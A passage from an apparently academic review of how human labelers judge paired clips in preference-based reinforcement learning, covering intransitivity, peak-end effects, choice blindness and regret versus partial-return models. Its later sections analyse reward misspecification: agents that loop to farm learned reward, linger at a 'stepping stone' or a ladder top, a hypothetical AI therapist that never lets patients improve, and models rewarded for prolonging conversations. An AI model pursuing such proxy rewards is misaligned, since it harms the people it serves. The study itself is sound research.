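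Both results could also be explained by people answering as teachers, who may choose the clip they want the agent to learn from even if they think the other is better. Dandekar and colleagues encouraged this by telling labelers that their answers would improve a self-driving car. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people in a bargaining game rejected more unfair offers when they believed their choices would train an AI system, even though each rejection cost them money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work as evidence that labelers sometimes override their own judgment to instill a norm.

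If labelers judge clips by what their answers will teach the car, a nervous labeler might choose the car that stays behind the slow driver while fully agreeing that the overtake was well executed. An experimenter could test this by showing all labelers the same videos in the same pairs, but telling half that their answers will train the car and the other half that they are only rating recordings. If the crash video affects only the first group's choices, labelers are judging what their answers will teach.

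## Evidence on whether errors are random or systematic

No score predicts labelers' choices very well. Even with weights fitted to the data, the best formula in the delivery task lowered the log loss only from 0.693 to 0.548. Under the noisy-rational model, the remaining error comes from random slips, while under heuristic models much of it comes from shortcuts. The two kinds of model make different predictions about cycles, which moments affect choices, repeated answers and response times. Most of the relevant experiments used gambles, pain or text, so some of their results apply to clips better than others.

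### Cycles in human choices

A labeler with fixed scores and logistic errors should never have a stable cycle. In 1969, Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disk, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose between neighbors by prize, but between the two most extreme gambles by the chance of winning. From 18 students, he selected eight whose early answers leaned this way and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. He counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and reported consistent, predictable cycles.

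In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed the data with a more suitable test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object to the criterion itself. They describe a professor who chooses among three meeting places, A, B and C, and always picks the one nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is consistent within each day but changes from day to day. Over the three days, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which looks like a cycle.

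They therefore test whether some mixture of consistent rankings could produce a person's choices. For three options, the condition is

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

because any single ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the three statements. The professor's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. A colleague who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but C over A 30% of the time, has a total of 2.1 and fails, even though his majority choices contain no cycle. The labeler who compared delivery robots with thresholds and pressed the wrong button 10% of the time would have a total of 2.7, so this test could easily detect a stable shortcut of that kind.

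Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They applied the test to Tversky's data and many of the other studies, and found violations about as often as a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce by chance. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several later attempts failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern, including the one in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007).

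This is good evidence that stable cycles are rare, even with gambles designed to produce them, but it gives the noisy-rational model little support. Under the logistic rule, someone who picks A over B and B over C two thirds of the time each must pick C over A only 20% of the time, whereas the professor does so 67% of the time. Her choices fit a changing ranking but not fixed scores. Passing the test also doesn't show that nobody uses thresholds, because a person who follows a cyclic shortcut half the time and the opposite ranking the other half can have a total of exactly 2 and still pass.

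I would expect cycles to be at least as rare in ordinary clip data, where nobody has tuned the differences to a labeler's thresholds.

### New tests for cycles and poor fit

Researchers often measure inconsistency by counting cycles, but the count can be misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 items in which reversing one preference creates 100 cycles, while reversing a different preference creates only one cycle.

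Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, instead fit a score to each item and measure how far each pair's average result is from the difference between the two items' scores. Their main test is for graded results, such as winning margins. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles, it detected the lack of fit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the classical count of cycles.

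When applied to nine seasons of NBA basketball, the test rejected a single scale of team strength at the 5% level in every season. The largest p-value was 0.045, and most were far below 0.001. Some teams may match up especially well against others, but the poor fit could also come from home advantage, injuries or trades, which the model leaves out. Basketball results are also not evidence of how people judge.

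The test for cycles needs closed loops of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Without them, some set of scores fits every average exactly. When answers are graded and each pair is compared only once, the test also can't distinguish cycles from noise unless the researcher identifies some items in advance as free of cycles. A typical clip dataset has one answer per pair and few closed loops, so it can hardly reveal a cycle.

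A test that finds no cycles may just have too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that majority choices are inconsistent until the data show otherwise. If a labeler picks A over B, B over C and A over C 75% of the time each, about 17 answers per pair are enough to confirm consistency at the 5% level. At 60%, it takes about 105. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated data.

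*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) measures how much of a set of choices is cyclic. It splits the log odds for each pair into a difference in scores and a cyclic remainder. For the threshold labeler with 10% slips, the log odds are ln 9, or 2.2, for each pair around the cycle, so the three clips have equal scores and the log odds consist entirely of the cyclic remainder. In a mixed case, the method would show how much of the labeler's behavior a reward function could capture. The paper applies the method to dominance contests between animals, so it still needs to be tested on human judgments.

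### Cycles in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human labelers, and these models produce cycles too. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models, already one to two years old, compare long answers to questions. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They prompted each model three times per pair and used the majority answer, which removes some of the randomness. They don't report a rate for people, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models are more or less consistent than human labelers.

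*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) provides stronger evidence that such inconsistencies are more than sampling noise. When GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to choose whom to sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Violations remained significant for every combination of model and dataset after controls for option order and prompt wording. The paper attributes the choices to several orderings instead of one, similar to the professor's changing rankings.

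These results from language models are not evidence about people. A model may have picked up human inconsistencies from its training data, but its cycles could equally come from how it processes a prompt. A developer who replaces human labelers with a model needs to test the model's errors separately.

### Peaks, endings and duration

The best-known evidence for systematic errors in judging a sequence of events comes from experiments on pain. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 men hold a hand in cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the men had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 (69%) chose the longer one.

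Anyone who wanted to minimize total pain would have chosen the shorter trial, since the longer one included the same pain plus more. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who chose the longer trial runs from about 51% to 82%. But among the men who reported that the pain had eased at the end, about 80% chose the longer trial, as the peak-end rule predicts.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 people during a colonoscopy and 133 during a treatment for kidney stones. The patients rated their pain throughout the procedure and later judged their total pain. Their judgments correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes. The length of the procedure varied greatly but had little effect on these judgments.

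These are correlations, so the later randomized trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) is more convincing. For about half of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which prolonged the procedure but was less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others.

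Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 58 samples totaling about 12,500 people in their meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* The average of the peak and the end correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations of an experience, and duration had almost no effect. However, the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

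In the cold-water experiment, the extra 30 seconds lowered the average pain as well as the pain at the end, so a man who judged by the average should also have chosen the longer trial. The experiment is strong evidence against the view that people judge an experience by adding up its moments, but it can't separate the peak-end rule from averaging. When two clips are the same length, as in most comparisons, the average and the sum always rank them the same way, so duration neglect, the most robust finding in this literature, makes no difference. It could matter when one clip ends early or when labelers compare whole episodes.

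The experiment closest to a labeler watching clips is in *Duration neglect in retrospective evaluations of affective episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993), where 32 people watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. Their overall ratings again depended on a few moments and hardly on duration. But they rated how the films made them feel, while a labeler has to judge what an agent did.

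### Which moments count in clips of agents

Researchers who work with clips have mostly borrowed the peak-end rule without measuring it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that labelers may give too much weight to late or intense moments. As a remedy, it showed the two videos side by side, which should keep the second video from having an advantage over the first. It is less clear why this would stop the end of both videos from counting too much, and the paper expresses hope only for a partial effect. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) assumes that an agent's behavior seems better and better up to a peak, then worse until a person steps in. The paper uses this assumption, which was inspired by the peak-end rule, to extract training data from corrections and does not test how people weigh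 moments.

The closest thing to a measurement is in *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). Its system scores a clip by a weighted sum of the rewards at each step, and learns both the rewards and the weights from human comparisons. A step's weight can depend on the entire clip. Kim and colleagues found that the weights were uneven, with high values at events that looked critical to the task.

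These weights can't be read directly as a record of what labelers paid attention to, because a clip's score depends only on the product of each step's weight and reward. A step with a reward of 2 and a weight of 1 contributes the same as a step with a reward of 1 and a weight of 2. Under partial return, a crash can also count for more than a stretch of empty road if it has a larger penalty. A weight counts as a bias only if it depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the same event happens in the middle of the clip or at the end.

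Even giving extra weight to the ending might not be a bias. In the delivery task, people gave the value of the last state nearly full weight, because where the van ends up affects what it can earn later. A labeler who looks ahead and one who just remembers the ending best can make the same choices. An experimenter could tell them apart with pairs in which both clips start in the same state, finish the task and contain the same events in a different order. If the task has no randomness or discounting, partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict a tie, while the peak-end rule predicts that people will choose the clip with the better ending. I know of no such experiment with clips of agents, and the three-step clips of the delivery task would be too short to test this well.

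### Repeated answers and swapped choices

If errors are random and depend on the gap in scores, people should change their minds mostly about close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test with chatbot answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

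If every disagreement was a reversal and all pairs were equally hard, 68% agreement would mean that people chose their usual favorite 80% of the time. Even a perfect model would then have a log loss of 0.50. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as the noisy-rational model predicts, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. More surprisingly, people failed to repeat a quarter of their strong preferences. Either many of those preferences were not strong, or something other than the gap in scores had changed.

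In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested stability with choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice to see if they notice. In the original experiment (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu had 50 online participants each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four of these trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

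This result is easy to overinterpret because the swap came after the choice, so a system would still learn from the label the person had given. Someone can choose for a good reason and forget the details a second later, especially when the text is unfamiliar and the page shows only one answer. Some participants also seem to have noticed more than they reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it, but some explanations described the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness.

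The experiment does undermine the use of written justifications as a check on labels, because people can produce a plausible justification for a choice they didn't make. It would also be a concern if labelers revised their answers after such a page, or if a swap affected their later choices, as Wu notes has happened with faces. The rate of missed swaps might be quite different for clips, and should be higher for two similar walks than for a robot that fell over and one that didn't.

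Wu also falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These results again concern AI judges, whose apparent memory of a choice can depend on whether the earlier text is still in the conversation.

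### Whether labels reflect preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that some labels don't express a genuine preference, looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets about chatbots. In the first, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. They classified another 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot.

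In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and another 0. The main figure for this dataset, 36% inconsistent, is less informative because it includes four pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other, so the ratings should have differed.

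Ghafouri and colleagues' most important claim is that less consistent people rated harm systematically lower, by about 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

Random answers could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a request deserves a rating of 80, and a careless person gives that rating half the time and a random number from 0 to 100 the other half. Random answers average 50, so this person's average is 65. Inconsistent people would then look more permissive about harmful requests even if they weren't. This effect still distorts average ratings, but it doesn't show that people share a bias.

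In comparisons, by contrast, a person who guesses half the time pulls the percentage of choices for the better clip toward 50% but not below it. So the 18.6% figure doesn't carry over to clips, though the evidence that wording and occasion affect people's answers probably does, at least where the labeler has no clear view.

### When errors average out

Defenders of current practice reply that one unreliable label matters little because a system learns from thousands of them. This is right if the errors are random. If each labeler picks the better clip 80% of the time, the majority of five independent labelers is right 94% of the time. Reversing a random 30% of the individual labels lowers the better clip's share from 80% to 62%. The gap in scores that the system infers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the order is still correct.

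Wu's tests with reward models, the networks that learn scores from comparisons, are consistent with this. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores was more sensitive, halving when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

Averaging fails when labelers tend to make the same mistake. If a misleading ending causes 60% of labelers to choose the worse clip, one labeler is right 40% of the time, the majority of five 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. More data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. Collecting one label per pair doesn't avoid the problem, because the system still averages over many pairs with the same feature.

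It can also fail when random errors are more common on some kinds of pairs than on others. If labelers find smoothness harder to judge than speed, a system that assumes one temperature for every pair will underestimate how much they care about smoothness.

Wu also reversed all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which did far more damage than reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps. Because every label is reversed, this test simulates a bias that labelers share on close pairs. It shows how harmful a systematic error can be, but not how common such errors are. Wu presents the result as a warning about uncertain labelers, since people are least sure about close pairs, but uncertain labelers would get about half of those pairs wrong, not all of them.

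### Contests between shortcuts and weighted sums

Some shortcuts and weighted sums predict identical choices, so fitting rival models to the same choices cannot always tell them apart, though it seems the most direct way to try. For pairs, elimination by aspects gives exactly the same probabilities as a model in which people add up the weights of each option's distinctive features and choose in proportion to the totals.

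Bergert and Nosofsky (2007), in *A Response-Time Approach to Comparing Generalized Rational and Take-the-Best Models of Decision Making*, used response times to get around this problem. People learned to judge which of two pictured insects was more poisonous from their body features. Bergert and Nosofsky chose pairs for which take-the-best and a weighted sum predict different response times, and most people's times fit take-the-best better.

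This is some of the best evidence for a shortcut, but the task suited one because the features were few, separate and easy to see, and people had learned from feedback which ones mattered. In *Empirical tests of a fast-and-frugal heuristic* (Newell, Weston and Shanks, 2003), people had to pay for each piece of information, which should encourage shortcuts, yet only about a third of them followed all the steps of take-the-best. A clip of a walking robot has no obvious list of features, so researchers would first have to find out what labelers look at. A delivery clip is more suitable because a collision, a coin and a delivery are distinct events.

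Peterson and colleagues, who collected the choices13k data, compared theories on a much larger scale, using nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to find the best version of each kind of theory. Expected utility theory, which lets the value of money follow a curve, did worse than prospect theory, which also lets people distort probabilities. The best theories let the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair. Peterson and colleagues summarized the pattern with a model that has two curves for money and two for probability, and mixes them in proportions that depend on both gambles.

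If an option's value depends on the other options, random error around a fixed score can't fully explain people's choices. But part of this dependence may come from pooling, since the choices13k data combine people with different attitudes to risk. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, also found more randomness in these data than in a laboratory study. Even when one gamble was better in every respect, people's choices were closer to an even split than in the laboratory. Adding random error to a network trained on the laboratory data made it predict choices13k much better.

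The largest contest gives some support to both sides, since people distort chances and amounts in systematic ways and online participants also make many random errors. Online labelers of clips probably make many random errors too. The systematic distortions depend on stated odds and prizes, which clips don't have, but it is worth testing whether one clip changes how people see the other.

### Varying the temperature where bias is likely

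Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose keeping the logistic rule but trusting some answers less than others. A language model estimates the probability D that a known bias influenced the labeler's choice. The rationality coefficient for that answer, the inverse of the temperature, is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount an answer and k sets how abruptly the discount begins. An answer that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence on the learned reward.

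One test of the variable-β method used questions designed to trigger biases, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The simulated labels favored the wrong answer three to one. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, only about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the variable β. The method still helped when the labels favored the wrong answer five to one, though accuracy fell to 53.5%.

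The large gain doesn't come from a better estimate of how noisy people are. If β depended only on the pair, it would have the same value for both possible answers. With three wrong labels for every correct one, the wrong answer would then score higher at any positive β, so raising the temperature couldn't correct the majority's bias.

The method works because D depends on which answer the labeler chose. If a biased choice gets β₁ and a correct choice gets β₂, the learned order is correct when β₂ is more than three times β₁. In effect, the language model's judgment overrides the labelers' choices. The results by type of bias support this. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types where the language model recognized the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it did little better than guess.

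With different values of β for the two answers, the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B don't generally add up to 1, so the formula is no longer a model of how people choose. It is better to think of it as a way of weighting evidence, which is sensible if the judge of bias is reliable.

To use it with clips, a developer would need a judge that can tell whether a labeler chose a clip because of a shortcut. That is harder than spotting a known fallacy in a text question. If a labeler prefers the clip with the better ending, the judge has to decide whether the labeler neglected the rest of the clip or correctly expected the agent to do well after the clip ends.

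## Which differences between models change the learned policy

A developer can be wrong about how labelers compare clips and still train the right policy, because some mistakes cancel out before they affect what the agent does. Other mistakes make the agent perform worse than a random policy.

### Advantage used as reward

A common mistake is probably to assume partial return when labelers judge by something closer to regret. The learned function then approximates the advantage, but the learner uses it as a reward and trains an agent to maximize its total.

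In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the estimate is exact. The proof relies on the fact that the highest advantage in every state is 0:

1. No step earns more than 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0.
2. Every state has an action that earns 0, so an agent that always takes such an action collects exactly 0. The value of every state is therefore 0.
3. The future is worth 0 wherever the agent goes, so the total to expect from an action is just what it earns immediately.
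4. The best actions are those that earn 0. These are also the optimal actions under the true reward, because their advantage is 0.

In the six-cell corridor, each step right earns 0 and each step left earns −2, or −1 in the leftmost cell. An agent that maximizes the total goes straight to the goal, as it would under the true reward.

The argument has a small gap when the task has no discounting and no penalty for waiting. Waiting then has an advantage of 0, so an agent could wait forever and never collect the reward at the goal. A small penalty per step prevents this.

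Step 3 works for any discount factor the developer chooses. This removes one problem with one-step clips, which is that they can't be used to infer the discount factor under partial return.

An agent may even learn faster from advantages than from the true reward. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding the change in state value to each reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the state values come from the optimal value function, the reward plus this change equals the advantage on average. The agent then finds out immediately whether a step was a mistake, instead of waiting for the consequences. In a simulation by Knox and colleagues with 100 tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward, and even less with exact advantages.

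All of this applies only in the environment where labelers judged the clips.

### Errors that create rewarding loops

A learned advantage is never exact, so its estimate for the best action in a state may be slightly above or below 0. When clips have equal length, the learner may also add an arbitrary constant to the advantage at every step.

Suppose the learner in the corridor adds 1.5. A step to the right then earns 1.5 and a step to the left earns −0.5, so a step in each direction earns 1 in total. An agent can repeat this loop forever, but reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards, so the agent avoids the goal. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate in each cell still goes right, because 1.5 is more than −0.5.

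The opposite error is to make every loop lose reward. The agent will then end the episode as soon as it can do so without losing much reward, even in a task where it should continue forever.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids, using simulated labelers who judged by regret. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

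Letting some clips run past the end of the episode helps here too. In 30 random tasks, this brought the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and improved the policies of agents that used the estimates as rewards.

Another option is to subtract the highest estimate in each state, so that the best action gets exactly 0. This removed every difference between the two kinds of agent in 90 small tasks. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if labelers actually judged by partial return. A developer who is sure that labelers judge by regret can choose the action with the highest estimate.

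### Policies learned from the delivery data

The 2022 delivery study also trained policies, and the added constant made the largest difference. The first round of human answers contained no clips that ended early. From these answers, a learner that assumed partial return scored −12.7 and one that assumed regret scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

The second round added clips that ended early, and most of the difference disappeared. The researchers divided all 1,812 answers into equal parts and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, defined as a score above 0.9. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. Its advantage in average return was significant at about 36 and 91 answers, but not at 18 (p = 0.076).

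When the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the models at any dataset size. The regret model needed fewer labels on the original map, but there is no clear evidence that its rewards transfer better.

The researchers also simulated labelers in 100 randomly generated, deterministic tasks. Each learner received answers from a labeler who followed the model that learner assumed. The table gives the number of tasks in which the learned policy was near-optimal.

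| Number of answers | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

These figures show that regret answers contain more useful information when labelers judge by regret, but not how much a developer would gain from assuming regret when labelers judge in some other way.

Random rewards widened the gap between regret and partial return. In one set of ten tasks, certain cells gave a reward of either 1,000 or -50 with equal probability, so an optimal agent would seek them out. Learning with the regret model produced near-optimal policies in all ten tasks, while the partial return model produced none, even with 3,000 answers from a noisy labeler. With rewards this large, the labeler almost never makes an error, so the answers contain little information beyond how the outcomes rank.

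### Learning the policy without a reward function

Finding the highest-rated action is easy when there are only four directions to choose from, but hard when a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Contrastive preference learning, introduced by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), avoids this search by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

It uses a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behavior varied. The optimal policy in this version satisfies

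advantage of action a in state s = α × ln π(a | s),

where α is the weight on variety. The method replaces the advantages in the regret model with these log probabilities, so a clip's score becomes

score = α × sum over steps of ln π(a | s).

As before, the logistic rule turns two scores into a choice probability. The system adjusts the policy to reduce the log loss, which in effect makes the actions in the chosen clip more likely relative to those in the rejected clip. This method doesn't need a separate reward function or a second stage of reinforcement learning.

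In the corridor, suppose 80% of people prefer two steps right to two steps left, and the policy goes right with the same probability p in every cell. The scores are 2α ln p for two steps right and 2α ln(1 − p) for two steps left, where α is the weight on variety. With α = 1, the best fit is p = 2/3, so the agent goes the wrong way a third of the time. With α = 0.1, the same answers give p = 0.999. For the same level of disagreement among people, a smaller α makes the agent follow the majority preference more consistently.

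This method can't produce rewarding loops from an arbitrary constant, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. However, it doesn't produce a reward function that can be reused when the environment changes, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labelers judge by regret.

### Single responses and longer tasks

When a language model gives one response and the exchange ends there, partial return and negative regret give the same gap between two responses. Suppose response A is worth 3 to the labeler, response B is worth 1, and the best possible response would be worth 5. The partial returns are 3 and 1, and the negative regrets are −2 and −4, so the gap is 2 either way. Choosing the wrong one of these scores therefore doesn't change the learned policy, although shortcuts and biased errors still can.

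In a conversation, the scores can rank replies differently. Suppose a user asks a vague question. Guessing an answer is worth 1 now and 1 later, while asking for clarification is worth 0 now and 4 later. A labeler who counts only the reply itself prefers the guess by 1, but one who judges by regret prefers the clarifying question by 2.

Knox and colleagues point out that early chat systems such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow used comparisons of replies within a conversation, but trained the model as if each reply were the last, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. This training is correct if labelers judge by regret, because the learned number already accounts for the rest of the conversation, but if they judge by partial return, it ignores everything a reply leads to. The code is the same under both interpretations, which may help explain why the method worked so well.

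The difference between the models matters again when a developer adds up the learned numbers over a whole conversation or a long task. If every reply's number is 0.5 too high, the error doesn't change which reply is best now, but over many replies it rewards the language model for prolonging the conversation. Learning an actual reward function under the regret model would avoid this, but it would require estimating optimal behavior again each time the candidate reward function changed, which is difficult for tasks as complex as dialogue.

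The training gains that Kim and colleagues report for their regret-based method don't necessarily mean that the two scores favor different policies. An agent can also improve faster because it gets more immediate feedback, as the simulations with learned advantages show.

### Assuming the wrong score

Marklund and Van Roy compared true and assumed scores and found that bootstrapped return was the safest assumption. Two of the failures they found are easy to reproduce with small numbers.

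In the first case, the labeler judges by partial return, but the learner assumes the labeler judges by regret. An agent can stay or move in each of two states, Good and Bad. In Good, staying gives a reward of -0.1 and moving gives 0. In Bad, both actions give -1. The best policy is to stay in Good, for a reward of -0.1 per step.

A labeler who counts only what happens in a one-step clip slightly prefers moving out of Good to staying there. The learning algorithm treats this preference as already accounting for the consequences, so it selects moving as the optimal action. The agent moves to Bad, where the labeler has no preference between the actions. If the agent leaves Bad half the time, its average cost rises to about 0.67 per step. Contrastive preference learning has the same weakness.

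(This version compares only clips that start in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy draw one-step clips from both states. The best-fitting advantages then make staying and moving equally good in Good, so the agent still has no reason to stay.)

The labeler prefers moving out of Good to moving out of Bad 73% of the time, but a learner that treats both moves as optimal predicts an even split. This mismatch raises the learner's log loss, so the error can be detected from the data.

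In the second failure, the labeler uses bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return. Two actions are available in the same state, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 0.5. In the recorded clips, the first happens to end in a state with value 1, and the second in a state with value −1. The clips' bootstrapped returns are therefore 1 and −0.5, so the labeler chooses the first clip 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough, the learner infers that the first action has the higher reward. This can happen even if the labeler's forecasts are perfectly accurate.

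The 2022 delivery study also simulated mismatches between the assumed and actual labeler in 100 tasks. Each learner did best with answers from the kind of labeler it assumed. Assuming partial return when labelers used regret worked better than the reverse. This fits the theory, since exact advantages can safely replace rewards but not vice versa.

A regret labeler who falsely believes the corridor wraps around would lead all three learners to train an agent that keeps walking into the left wall.

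### Means treated as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a more serious version of the second failure. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. On each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

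With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy is to keep going around the circuit, which earns an average reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is 5 instead of −1. An agent maximizing the learned reward will stay at the stepping stone, because staying earns a learned reward of 5 per step and the circuit averages only about 1. Its true reward is then −1 per step forever, the worst possible average.

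Ordinary reward learning can produce this error. Suppose the labeler judges by bootstrapped return with accurate forecasts and compares single steps from the same state. The reward for the shared starting state cancels, so the answers depend only on the value of the state each step leads to. A learner that uses partial return, with a reward for each state, can fit these answers only by treating that value as the state's reward. Relative to the starting state, the stepping stone is worth about 97 and the goal about 99. The learner therefore rewards the agent almost as much for being near the goal as for reaching it.

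The paper proves that this leads to the worst possible policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.01 in this example. A smaller error, where the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the state value, can also lead to the worst policy. Any fixed share of state value is enough when M is sufficiently large and ε sufficiently small.

If value is treated as reward, the agent receives reward for being in a promising position. Advantage differs because it subtracts the value of the position the agent was already in, so staying at the stepping stone has an advantage of about −2.

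In the delivery task, labelers gave the starting state half weight. Applied to one-step clips in this example, the weights from that task would give a learned reward of about 39 for staying at the stepping stone and an average of less than 2 for the circuit, so the agent would stay. Partly accounting for the starting state may therefore not be enough, though nobody has tested whether labelers would use the same weights here.

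The failure requires an environment where the agent can seldom revisit the most rewarding states but can easily remain in promising ones with low rewards. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran experiments on Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Because a cured patient stops coming, the therapist might keep assigning one-minute exercises and never progress to longer ones.

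### Labelers who misjudge the agent

A labeler can also teach the wrong policy by expecting too much or too little of the agent. Dandekar and colleagues limit the possible damage with a theorem. Let δ be the labeler's error about the long-run value of one action in one state, measured against the beliefs that would lead to the best trained policy. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ).

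The error matters only if it makes a worse action look best, which can happen only if that action is worse by less than δ. The agent therefore loses at most δ on each visit to that state. In the worst case, it returns to the state at every step, so the bound is δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the bound is 100, so the theorem guarantees little in long tasks. It also assumes that clips last one step, answers contain no random error, and the policy follows every answer.

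Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to several errors by replacing δ with the largest one. This seems slightly too optimistic. If a labeler overrates one action by δ and underrates another by δ in the same state, the agent can choose an action that is worse by almost 2δ.

Another simulation used a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent took random actions some of the time, and the simulated labelers differed in how often they thought this happened. The agent learned from their answers through contrastive preference learning. The table gives the average return, with the result for a correct belief in bold.

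| Labeler assumes | No random actions | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

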